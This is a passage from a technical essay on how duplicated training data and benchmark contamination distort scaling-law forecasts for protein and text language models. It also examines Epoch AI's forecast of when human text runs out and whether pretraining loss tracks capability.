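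GigaRef's designs might also do better in *E. coli* because many metagenomic proteins come from bacteria. Part of the gain from GigaRef would then come from matching the test organism.

*Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* describes ProGen3, a family of next-token models with up to 46 billion parameters. The largest was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, drawn from 3.4 billion full-length proteins with an optimized sampling scheme. The full collection has 1.1 trillion tokens, according to Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3*, so training was equivalent to about 1.4 passes through it. Larger ProGen3 models generated a wider range of proteins. But Hou and colleagues report that, without laboratory data, the versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters predicted the effects of mutations better than those with 10 and 46 billion. After training on some laboratory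 measurements, larger models tended to do better, so the extra parameters and data had helped them learn something that their probability scores did not reflect.

The ESM family shows the same split. ESM C, the successor to ESM-2, also predicts mutation effects best at moderate probabilities, as Hou and colleagues found. But Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that the accuracy of ESMFold2, a structure predictor built on the 6-billion-parameter ESM C, grows steadily with the logarithm of the language model's training compute. Compute depends on both model size and the number of training tokens, so this trend can't be attributed to data alone.

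*ProteomeLM* (Malbranke, Zalaffi and Bitbol, 2026), by contrast, found that the model's own loss stopped improving with size. The model was trained on whole proteomes, with each protein in place of a token. It receives a numerical summary of each protein from ESM C and has to reconstruct half of the summaries from the rest. The training data was 160 million proteins from about 32,000 proteomes, repeated 210 times. The loss improved steadily from 5.6 million to 112 million parameters, but the 328-million-parameter version did no better than the 112-million one and sometimes did worse.

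Malbranke and colleagues attribute the flat loss curve to overfitting, because the largest model has more parameters than there are unique proteins. Variants with other numbers of layers and attention heads behaved similarly early in training, which suggests that the data was the limit. The proteomes also overlap, so the 160 million proteins probably amount to far fewer independent examples. Even so, the largest version was the best at identifying genes that an organism needs to survive, so larger models can still improve on some tasks when the loss curve is flat.

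### Heavily sequenced species

Adding sequences changes the balance of species as well as the total. Arcadia Science (2024) points out that public protein databases grew without a plan to sample the range of life evenly. Ding and Steinhardt found in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* that models give systematically higher probabilities to proteins from some species, whatever the protein. They traced much of the bias to the unequal numbers of sequences per species in the databases. According to a summary by Valence Labs, species identity explained between 26% and 69% of the variation in probability, depending on the model, after controlling for the type of protein.

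Protein designers often choose candidates by the probability a model assigns them, so the bias can steer designers towards the sequences of well-studied organisms. This may not matter much for a protein meant to work in *E. coli* or in human cells. For an enzyme from a microbe that lives in hot springs, the bias could favour changes that remove its heat tolerance.

The bias also affects how a forecaster should interpret the loss. If the held-out sequences come from the same databases, well-sampled species dominate them too, and another thousand *E. coli* genomes could lower the average loss without improving predictions for poorly sampled groups. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin et al., 2026) found that ESM models predict viral proteins less well than cellular ones, and that how much larger models narrow the gap varies widely between viral families.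 A single scaling curve would average over these differences.

### What close relatives teach

Deleting related sequences to correct imbalance also removes useful information. EVE trains a separate model for each protein, using only its aligned relatives. Hou and colleagues looked at the 10% of positions where each model was most confident in the natural amino acid, and counted how many of the 19 possible substitutions were harmful in the laboratory. The average was 12.8 for EVE and 9.0 for the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2. EVE's confidence was therefore the better guide to which positions matter, although each EVE model was trained on a tiny fraction as many sequences as ESM-2.

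Family models usually keep related sequences but apply the similarity weighting described earlier. *Fast and accurate multivariate Gaussian modeling of protein families* (2014) treats this weighting as a generalization of deleting repeated sequences.

Some general models take related sequences as input. *PoET* (2023) reads a set of them before it scores a variant, and it had the best average correlation on ProteinGym among the methods compared. But adding relatives lowered the score of Microsoft's best 3-billion-parameter model from 0.417 to about 0.37, even though it made sequences much easier to predict, with a perplexity below 4. Hou and colleagues suggest that the extra confidence could itself be the problem. For ESMFold2, adding aligned relatives raised the success rate on antibody–antigen complexes from 50% to 53%. That increase is roughly the margin of error, which suggests that the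 language model had already learned most of the information in the relatives.

Antibodies are the clearest case of near-copies that carry information. They share most of their sequence because cells assemble them from a limited set of gene segments, and they differ mainly in the short regions that bind a target. In *AntiRef*, Briney (2023) clustered 451 million human antibody sequences and judged UniRef's thresholds unsuitable for them, because a few changes in the binding regions can give an antibody a very different structure or function. Even clustering at 90% identity removed 65% of the sequences. A forecaster who applied UniRef's 50% threshold would treat antibodies that bind different targets as copies.

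## When the test data overlaps with the training data

Redundancy also distorts measured loss when a held-out passage has a near-copy in the training data, because a model can then predict the passage partly from memory.

### Loss on copied and unique text

Lee and colleagues searched the training sets of the four corpora they deduplicated for near-copies of validation examples. They found them for 4.6% of the validation examples in C4, 4.9% in One Billion Word, 14.4% in RealNews and 0.7% in Wikipedia. They then tested models that other teams had trained on these corpora. Transformer-XL, trained on One Billion Word, had a perplexity of 10.1 on the examples with near-copies and 23.6 on the unique ones. GROVER-XL, trained on RealNews, had perplexities of 7.7 and 9.5.

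Recall explains part of the difference, since models that Lee and colleagues trained on deduplicated C4 had much higher perplexity on the copied C4 examples than a model trained on the original corpus. It may not explain all of it, because copied passages are often templates, which are easy to predict anyway.

To see what this does to a scaling curve, suppose that 5% of the held-out tokens have a copy in the training set, and that recall removes a share m of the loss on them. If L is the loss on new text, the measured loss is

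L × (1 − 0.05 × m)

If recall caused the whole difference, m was about 27% for Transformer-XL and 9% for GROVER-XL. L in the table comes from the refitted Chinchilla constants, with 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Loss on new text | Measured loss, m = 20% at every size | Measured loss, m = 10%, 20%, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.530 | 2.505 | 2.517 |
| 10 billion | 2.131 | 2.109 | 2.109 |
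| 100 billion | 1.955 | 1.936 | 1.926 |

When m is the same at every size, the whole curve drops by 1% and its slope hardly changes. When m rises with model size, the improvement from 10 to 100 billion parameters looks almost 5% larger than it is. The largest model then appears as good as one with twice the parameters and twice the training tokens, because the true curve is so flat at that scale.

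The two GROVER models that Lee and colleagues tested fit the second case. The smaller model's loss was 5% lower on copied examples than on unique ones, and the larger model's was 9% lower. The larger model's loss was 0.523 lower than the smaller one's on the official validation set, but 0.510 lower on the unique examples.

The share of test data that overlaps with the training data can also grow with the training set, as near-matches did in the corpus that Kazdan and colleagues sampled. Suppose 10% of the documents in a corpus have one duplicate each, and a developer holds out some documents at random. A training set made from 1% of the corpus will contain duplicates of about 0.1% of the held-out documents, while one made from nearly the whole corpus will contain duplicates of about 10%.

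### Recall in larger models

Experiments with random data give the clearest evidence that larger models memorize more. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on random sequences of 100 bits, which a model can predict only by remembering them. The amount a model could memorize grew in proportion to its number of parameters, at 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Larger models also needed fewer exposures to memorize a sequence, because memorizing many sequences makes a model faster at memorizing new ones. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some new sequences after seeing them once.

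Models rarely lack the capacity to memorize benchmark questions. At 0.5 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store about 60 megabytes, while 10,000 questions of 500 characters take up 5 megabytes. Memorization depends more on how often a question appears in the training data and how much other text the data contains.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested this by inserting questions from seven benchmarks into training data. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter and kept 10,000 questions out of training. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly.

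| Parameters | Unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

From the smallest to the largest model, accuracy rose by 10 points on unseen questions and by 19 on questions seen four times. A forecaster who had only the second set of scores would overestimate the rate of progress by a factor of about two. But the advantage from four copies levelled off at about 16 points between the two largest models, and Bordt and colleagues found no steady trend when parameters and tokens grew together. Even the smallest model had memorized nearly all the questions it saw 144 times, so accuracy on those questions stayed flat as models grew.

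Copies of test questions in the training data raise accuracy less when a model trains on more text. When a 124-million-parameter model trained on 15 times the usual number of tokens, 12 copies of a question no longer made a measurable difference. Models also forget the copies as training continues. Four insertions raised the accuracy of OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, by 17 points, but another 25,000 training steps on clean text removed 87% of that gain. Many recent models train on over ten times the amount of text that the Chinchilla scaling law recommends, which should limit the damage from a few stray copies.

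However, these experiments hold the number of copies fixed as the text grows. A larger sample of the same web pages also contains more copies, so dilution may help less in practice.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted test questions into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. With 100 billion training tokens, a single copy of a question raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks, and the larger model memorized from fewer copies. Seeing some of a benchmark's questions mostly did not help the models answer the others, and seeing paraphrases of MMLU questions did not help them answer the originals. However, models trained on several versions of a made-up person's biography could answer new queries about that person. At this size, semantic duplicates of a test question may therefore be harmless, but semantic duplicates of a passage containing the answer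 may still raise scores.

### Benchmarks found in web text

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search index for 46 terabytes of web text and searched it for the test questions from 24 benchmarks. They split each question into overlapping 50-character strings and counted it as contaminated if at least 80% of the strings appeared in the text. Some of the percentages of contaminated questions are shown below. The last two columns are for Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025.

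| Benchmark | The Pile (text to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (text to 2022) | CC-2025-05 | CC-2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

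DCLM-baseline is about 13 times the size of the Pile, and most benchmarks overlap with it more. Newer benchmarks did not overlap with the older corpora but began to appear in the 2025 crawls. Corpus size does not fully explain the overlap, since the share of overlapping test data differs greatly even between the two snapshots.

The SQuAD figures need care because Xu and colleagues searched for the accompanying passages, not the questions, and a passage without its question helps a model much less. For the other benchmark types, they searched for the question. They used a language model to sort the matches, and in DCLM-baseline 83% of the contaminated items appeared with the correct answer in the same format as the benchmark. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion about a different corpus, FineWeb-Edu, where the matches for MMLU and two other benchmarks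 came from shared background passages and did not reveal answers.

A tiny share of a corpus can contain many test items. *FLUX* (2026) reports a search of 62 million documents for benchmark text. Only 243 documents (0.0004%) matched, but they affected 517 test items, 322 of them from MMLU. A forecaster therefore needs to know what share of the test set overlaps with the training data, because the share of training documents that match is of little use.

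Benchmarks based on public code are especially likely to overlap with training data. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public Python projects, and a model must write a fix that passes the project's tests. OpenAI concluded in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of progress. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks.

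The benchmark's flaws made recall more useful. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests require a function name that the task description never mentions, so a model that hasn't seen the real fix can only guess it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is 6.2% of the benchmark. Over the previous six months, the best published score had risen by 6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Recall could explain much of that rise, but perhaps not all of it, because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks. OpenAI didn't estimate how far contamination had inflated scores overall.

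OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found less contamination. OpenAI later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken too, though broken tasks are a separate problem from overlap.

### Relatives in protein test sets

Random splits are even more misleading for proteins, because so many sequences have close relatives. *UDSMProt* (Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) divided Swiss-Prot into training, validation and test sets in two ways. With a random split, the model had a perplexity of 6.88 and predicted 40.9% of amino acids correctly. With each UniRef50 cluster kept within a single set, perplexity rose to 11.75 and accuracy fell to 24.4%.

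The loss was 0.54 lower on the random split than on the cluster split. Random guessing has a loss of 3.00, so the improvement over guessing was 1.07 on the random split and 0.53 on the cluster split. Measured on the random split, the model therefore appears to have learned about twice as much.

The two models did equally well when Strodthoff and colleagues adapted them to tasks such as predicting an enzyme's function. That makes sense, because each had trained on about 90% of the same database. They had learned roughly the same things, but their losses were measured on test sets of very different difficulty. A large gap in loss between two protein models may therefore be no guide to which is more capable, unless both were evaluated on the same test set.

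Audits of recent models find less overlap. *LEMON-ZEST* (Banerjee, Alvarez-Carreño and Petrov, 2026) describes a model that recognizes distantly related proteins. None of its 726,922 fine-tuning sequences was identical to a sequence in any of the paper's benchmarks, but about 10% of the benchmark domains (independently folding parts of proteins) had at least 70% identity to a training sequence, and about 2.5% had at least 90%. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that the results reflect generalization and not memorization.

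The audit supports only part of that conclusion. It didn't cover the roughly 90 million UniRef90 sequences used to pretrain the model, which probably include close relatives of many benchmark proteins. The benchmarks limit sequence identity between proteins within the test set, but not between the test and training sets.

### Splitting by cluster

The usual remedy is to cluster the whole dataset, then assign each cluster entirely to training or testing, as in the UniRef50 split. Drawing a new random split does not help. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined a benchmark of scanned documents and found that 35.2% of the test documents and 35.4% of the validation documents had near-copies in the training set. The shares are almost equal because the duplicates are spread evenly through the collection, so any random split would have about as much overlap.

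Splitting data by cluster can still leave close relatives of test sequences in the training set. In the earlier UniRef example, protein B can join A's cluster while also resembling C, which has its own cluster. If A's cluster goes to training and C's to testing, C has a close relative, B, in the training set. *Refnd* (2026) measured this overlap for short protein chains at a 50% identity limit. Under a random split, many test sequences were nearly identical to a training sequence. Ordinary clustering reduced the overlap but left a substantial fraction of test sequences above the limit. A method that also checks for neighbours across clusters left only a few.

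The limit on similarity between training and test data determines how hard the test is. *ProteinShake*, a set of protein benchmarks, offers limits on sequence similarity from 30% to 90%, with 70% a common choice, and a stricter split by three-dimensional structure. Scores are usually highest on random splits, lower on sequence-based splits and lowest on structure-based splits, according to *Learning Protein Structure-Function Relationships through Knowledge-guided Representation Decomposition* (2026).

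The sequence-identity threshold should match how far the intended targets are from the training data. A well-studied enzyme already has hundreds of relatives in the database, and a model used to improve it will have trained on them. For that purpose, a 50% split makes the model look worse than it is. Someone searching seawater DNA for new protein families needs that stricter split, and so does a forecast of how well models will do on such proteins. Sequence identity is no use for separating mutations within one protein, so Spinner and colleagues had to keep whole positions out of training instead.

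Developers can avoid this overlap without discarding training data. Strodthoff and colleagues trained their enzyme classifiers on every sequence in the training clusters but tested them on one sequence from each test cluster. For text, Lee and colleagues instead deleted the training copy of each duplicate and kept the test copy.

Removing overlap sometimes has little effect on test results. *Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* (2025) describes an extra training stage that teaches protein models about substructures. Its developers removed every protein with more than 30% similarity to a test protein from that stage, and benchmark results stayed about the same. Like the *LEMON-ZEST* audit, this check did not filter the pretraining data. In *EnzML*, De Ferrari, Aitken and colleagues (2012) predicted enzyme functions with over 98% accuracy and confirmed their results after reducing the data to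 UniRef50 representatives. Their method relied on sequence signatures that distant relatives share, so removing close relatives kept most of the useful evidence.

### When overlap biases a forecast

Overlap nearly always makes a model look more capable than it is, but it doesn't always make a forecast wrong. If the same share of the test set overlaps at every model size, and recall helps every model about equally, the error mostly ends up in the fitted floor, E. Forecasts of the score on that test will then be accurate and comparisons between models will be fair, but the absolute level will be wrong for new text.

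The forecast goes wrong when the benefit from recalling test items changes with scale. If that benefit grows across the runs used to fit the curve, the curve is too steep and the extrapolation too optimistic. If the small runs contain no copies of the test because they used small samples, but the large run does contain copies, the large run will beat its forecast. A forecaster who then adjusts the law to match that result will mistake recall for a gain from scaling and expect it again in the next run.

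Heavy contamination can instead lead a forecaster to conclude mistakenly that progress has ended, because scores stop rising once models have memorized most of a benchmark. Scores plateaued in this way on the questions that Bordt and colleagues inserted 144 times. Switching to a clean benchmark then produces a sudden drop in scores, even though the models have not become worse.

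## Correcting a forecast for redundant data

After cleaning the held-out text, a forecaster still has to choose a value for D in the scaling law. For this choice, the level of redundancy in the training data matters less than whether it changes between the small runs and the large one.

### Constant and growing redundancy

If a constant share of the data is redundant, the fitted B absorbs the effect, and the extrapolation works as well as it would on clean data.

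Now suppose that copies teach a model nothing and that the number of unique tokens, U, grows more slowly than the raw count, as U = k × D^s with s below 1. The data term, B/U^β, becomes

B × k^(−β) / D^(sβ)

Redundancy lowers the exponent from β to sβ, which no choice of B can offset. With β = 0.3, using 100 times as much data divides the data term by 4.0 if all of the data is new. If s is 0.69, the exponent relating UniRef50's growth to UniRef100's between 2014 and 2026, the same increase divides the term by only 2.6.

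Web text may be more redundant. The number of distinct documents grew roughly fivefold between Fang and colleagues' two versions of DCLM-baseline, which corresponds to s = 0.54, although this is a single comparison. The table shows how many times smaller the data term becomes for each exponent, with β = 0.3.

| Growth in raw tokens | s = 1 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.69 | s = 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
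| 100 times | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 times | 7.9 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

To get the benefit of 100 times as much new data, a developer would need about 790 times as many raw tokens at s = 0.69 and about 5,000 times as many at s = 0.54.

Whether a forecast needs this correction depends on the data behind the scaling ladder. Small runs on successive releases of a growing database already reflect the slower growth, while small random samples of one corpus hide it. In general, suppose that unique data grows with exponent s₁ across the ladder and s₂ from the ladder's largest run to the planned one. The forecast data term is then too small by a factor of

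G^(β(s₁ − s₂))

where G is the planned run's token count divided by that of the largest small run.

For example, a developer might use a ladder of nearly clean runs of up to 100 billion tokens to forecast the loss of a run with 10 trillion tokens and 500 billion parameters. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the forecast data term is 0.037. If s₂ is 0.69, the true term is 0.062. Redundancy doesn't change the model term of 0.041, so the loss above the floor rises by about a third, from 0.078 to 0.103. A run on entirely new data could reach the same loss with about a fifth of the compute.

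Developers who remove copies before training avoid that waste. They train on U tokens, so the original β applies, but they need to collect 790 times as many raw tokens to get 100 times as many unique ones. For them, the correction applies to the forecast of how much data exists.

A developer can estimate s by deduplicating nested random samples of the planned corpus (say 1%, 10% and all of it) at the same threshold and comparing the unique counts. The estimate holds only for more data of the same kind. For example, metagenomic sequencing increased the number of protein clusters faster than the number of sequences, which amounts to an s above 1. When copies are partly useful, effective sample size is a better input than a unique count. For a fixed pool, the collision-corrected law of Kazdan and colleagues replaces the changed exponent with a penalty that grows with compute.

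### Epoch AI's forecast of when text runs out

The best-known forecast of data supply comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the stock of public text written by people with the amount that the largest language models train on. In their 2024 revision, they concluded that models would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

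The estimate of the stock starts with the size of Google's search index. The team chose 100 words whose frequency it knew from a clean web corpus, looked up how many results Google reported for each, and scaled up to about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Pages in Common Crawl average 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the central values give about 440 trillion tokens. The team's simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each value, gave a median of 510 trillion and an interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

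Two adjustments turn this raw stock into an effective stock. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could train on 10–40% of web text without significantly hurting performance, and that repeated passes could multiply the useful data by up to 5. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives a multiplier of 2 to 5 and an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. A usable share of 20% and a multiplier of 3 reproduce the central figure, since 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 is 306 trillion.

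To project demand for data, the team fitted a trend to the training datasets of about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. These datasets had grown by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of 2.4), and the largest had reached about 10 trillion tokens. The team also made a second projection from expected training compute C, assuming 20 tokens per parameter, which gives √(20C/6) tokens. The final forecast weights the two projections equally.

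This calculation has no separate term for near-duplicates. The 10–40% range applies to web data after deduplication, but the 510 trillion tokens it multiplies include any copies in Google's index. It is unclear from the two studies behind the range whether it already accounts for duplicates. One cut its data by about 30% through filtering, not counting deduplication. The other first reduced raw Common Crawl text to 20% of its size by standard methods, then found that half of the remainder gave the best results. The 10% lower end is therefore a share of the raw text and already accounts for any copies the standard methods removed, but the upper end probably doesn't account for duplicates.

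Elsewhere, Villalobos and colleagues did account for duplicates. They assumed that only 10% of emails are unique, because so many are advertisements and newsletters, and they excluded astronomical and genomic data partly because it is extremely redundant.

The size of the missing term is uncertain. Exact duplicates made up 17% of documents in K2-V2's data, which would mean the stock is overstated by a factor of 1.2. Near-duplicates made up 83% of the larger version of DCLM-baseline, which would mean a factor of about 6. But Common Crawl visits the same pages repeatedly. According to Villalobos and colleagues, its 250 billion pages come from 75 billion distinct addresses, about 3.3 visits each. The search index should list each address once, so repeat visits do not inflate their estimate. If repeat visits account for a factor of 3.3 out of the 6, a factor of about 1.8 remains for copies at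 different addresses. I treat that as a guess, because heavy filtering also changed the mix of pages in DCLM-baseline.

### How far an error in the stock moves the date

Because datasets grow exponentially, the forecast date depends on the logarithm of the stock. If D₀ is the size of today's largest dataset, S the effective stock and g the annual growth in orders of magnitude, the stock lasts for

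log₁₀(S/D₀) / g

years. With 300 trillion tokens, 10 trillion in 2024 and g = 0.38, this gives 3.9 years. Overstating the stock by a factor f makes the date too late by log₁₀(f)/g years, whatever the size of the stock. The table gives this shift in years for the median growth rate and for both ends of the team's 95% interval.

| Overstatement of the stock | g = 0.27 | g = 0.38 | g = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
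| 1.2 times | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 times | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 6 times | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The search index might hide about a twofold error in the stock, which would move the date by less than ten months at the median growth rate. This correction is small compared with the other uncertainties in the forecast. The stock lasts 3.1 years at the fastest growth rate in the table and 5.5 years at the slowest, and the 2.4-year difference is equivalent to an eightfold error in the stock. If the errors are independent, uncertainty about the size of the web accounts for roughly three quarters of the variance in the stock estimate on a logarithmic scale.

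Other choices affect the forecast as much as duplicates do. Many developers train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Training with five times the recommended tokens per parameter uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much data for the same compute, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would make the stock of text run out a year earlier. With a hundred times as many tokens per parameter, Epoch AI's summary projects that the stock would run out in 2025. The original 2022 version of the forecast had high-quality text running out in 2024. Counting filtered web pages as high-quality text then raised the estimated stock fivefold, and allowing for repeated passes over the data raised it another two to five times. These changes moved the date to 2028.

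A stronger criticism is that the forecast is too optimistic about repeated passes. Without them, the usable stock is only about 100 trillion tokens, and datasets on the median trend would reach it 1.3 years earlier. The estimated gain from repetition relies on Muennighoff and colleagues' effective-data formula, which never predicts harm from repetition. Adding Lovelace and colleagues' one-constant penalty to the refitted Chinchilla law gives a smaller gain. For a stock of 100 trillion tokens and a model with 20 training tokens per parameter, the loss is lowest at about two passes. If strong weight decay reduces the penalty by 70%, the best number of passes rises to about four, which is close to Epoch AI's assumption. This calculation extends the penalty to models about ten thousand times as large as those in the experiments, so it shows only that the gain is uncertain.

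Duplicates in the stock also add to the repetition from multiple passes. If every page occurred twice, four passes would show each page to the model eight times. Under the effective-data formula, that is equivalent to about 6.6 times the unique text. Counting the copies as new and then applying the gain for four passes would give about 7.5 times, which is only about an eighth too high. So a forecast that ignores duplicates is nearly right if training on a page eight times is useful, but too high by a factor of two if training on it more than four times is useless or harmful.

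For a model of 15 trillion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens, half of them copies that add nothing, the refitted Chinchilla law predicts a loss only 0.003 higher than if all the text were new. But loss falls so slowly at that scale that a run on new text would need only half the compute to match it.

### Dataset growth since the forecast

If the largest dataset grew 2.4 times a year, it would reach about 24 trillion tokens in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Meta exceeded this trend, using 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 and as many as 40 trillion for Llama 4 in 2025. Epoch AI's later growth estimates are also higher. *AI in 2030*, its 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that datasets for general-purpose models recently grew 2.7 times a year, and its page on dataset sizes gives 3.7 times for language models. Starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, datasets growing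 at these rates would exhaust the stock of 300 trillion in 3.4 and 2.6 years, compared with 3.9 in the original forecast. The choice of growth rate can therefore move the date by up to 1.3 years, more than a twofold error in the stock would.

Compute figures from 2026 suggest the opposite. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^26 operations correspond to about 18 trillion tokens. Even with five times as many tokens per parameter, the total is only 41 trillion, which is below the 2026 trend.

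backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that these are upper limits for pretraining, because the total includes reinforcement learning. A reply points out that the disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models, so the largest ones may have used more. Still, a leading developer was improving its models without the growth in text that the forecast assumes. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

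Epoch AI no longer treats human text as the decisive limit. *AI in 2030* expects the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of those of 2025. Under the Chinchilla rule, that requires about 32 times as many tokens. The largest training run Epoch AI listed, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which corresponds to 41 trillion tokens under the same rule. Multiplying this by 32 gives 1,300 trillion, over four times the effective stock. *AI in 2030* says finding so much data may be hard, but expects synthetic data and data from other media to fill the gap. It regards compute as the tighter limit, partly because reasoning models can turn compute into training data by generating attempts at problems.

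If that is right, the stock of human text no longer sets the date, but forecasts still have to account for redundancy. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. Adding that output to the stock would nominally raise it by 15% every year. Much of the output must consist of similar answers to common questions, and vocabulary grows more slowly in synthetic text than in human writing. The exponent s is therefore probably lower for synthetic text, but nobody has measured it at this scale. Counting synthetic tokens in full could cause a larger forecast error than ignoring duplicates on the web.

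### From loss to capability

Even a perfect forecast of loss gives only a rough forecast of what a model can do. Spinner and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Lourie and colleagues that found predictable scaling in only 39% of 46 tasks. On the others, performance rose and fell, got worse with scale or showed no trend.

Part of the reason is that loss depends only on the probability of the correct continuation, while accuracy on a multiple-choice question also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30 and a wrong answer 0.35, while another gives the correct answer 0.28 and each of three wrong answers 0.24. The second model has the higher loss (1.27 compared with 1.20), but it answers correctly and the first does not. Averaging over many questions and tasks removes some of this noise, so an index of many benchmarks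 should be easier to forecast than any one of them.

Such indices have not followed pretraining loss closely either. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Forecasters relying on the size of pretraining datasets would have had no reason to predict it.

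OpenAI's and Anthropic's models show how much the two measures can diverge. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the index and the losses come from OpenAI, both as Faisal reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

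These figures give a crude conversion from loss to capability. GPT-4.5's loss was about 3% lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. In the earlier example, growing redundancy raised the loss of a 10-trillion-token run by 0.025, or 1.3%, which would lower the score by about 4 points at the same rate. Reinforcement learning added 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with no change in loss. The conversion is based on only two models, which may have differed in other ways, and OpenAI's losses are not on the same scale as the Chinchilla law's. Still, it suggests that, for recent models, the error from redundancy was smaller than the error from leaving out later training.

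*AI in 2030* extrapolates benchmark scores directly instead of inferring capability from loss. This removes the need to count tokens, but it brings back the problem of overlap between benchmarks and training data. Epoch AI argues that such overfitting matters more for comparing models at a given time than for predicting progress over several years, because past benchmarks had the same problem and solving them still coincided with real gains. This argument holds only if the overlap does not grow from one generation of models to the next.

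### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements of perplexity for its models. He argued that building AI consists mainly of training a good compressor, or equivalently a good predictor, on a very large body of data, and that progress on this task is key to understanding advances in AI. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

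OpenAI's data supports part of this argument. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though GPT-4.5 did better. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. But loss fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards, so pretraining is again contributing to progress. A forecaster who stopped using loss in 2025 because it no longer explained progress would have missed that change.

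On 4 December, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He argued that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, so a cap on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also game a cap, since changes to training can make the measured loss worse without weakening the model. And a cap on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Kaplan thinks a model's loss gives a rough lower bound on its capability but no upper bound, and he would track a capability index measured after all training.

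The way loss is measured can also distort a forecast. Mowshowitz points out that scores depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, as well as on the data and training methods. Suppose a model assigns a 1,000-character passage a total loss of 500. If the tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, the loss is 2.0 per token, but with 200 longer tokens it is 2.5, although the model predicts the text equally well. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for this. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove most of the effect.

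Each developer measures loss on its own held-out data, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small. Two developers with equally good models will report different losses if only one removes near-copies of the training data from its sample. For a model like Chinchilla, a 1% difference in loss corresponds to a twofold difference in training compute, so a shared limit would need a shared rule for deduplicating held-out data.
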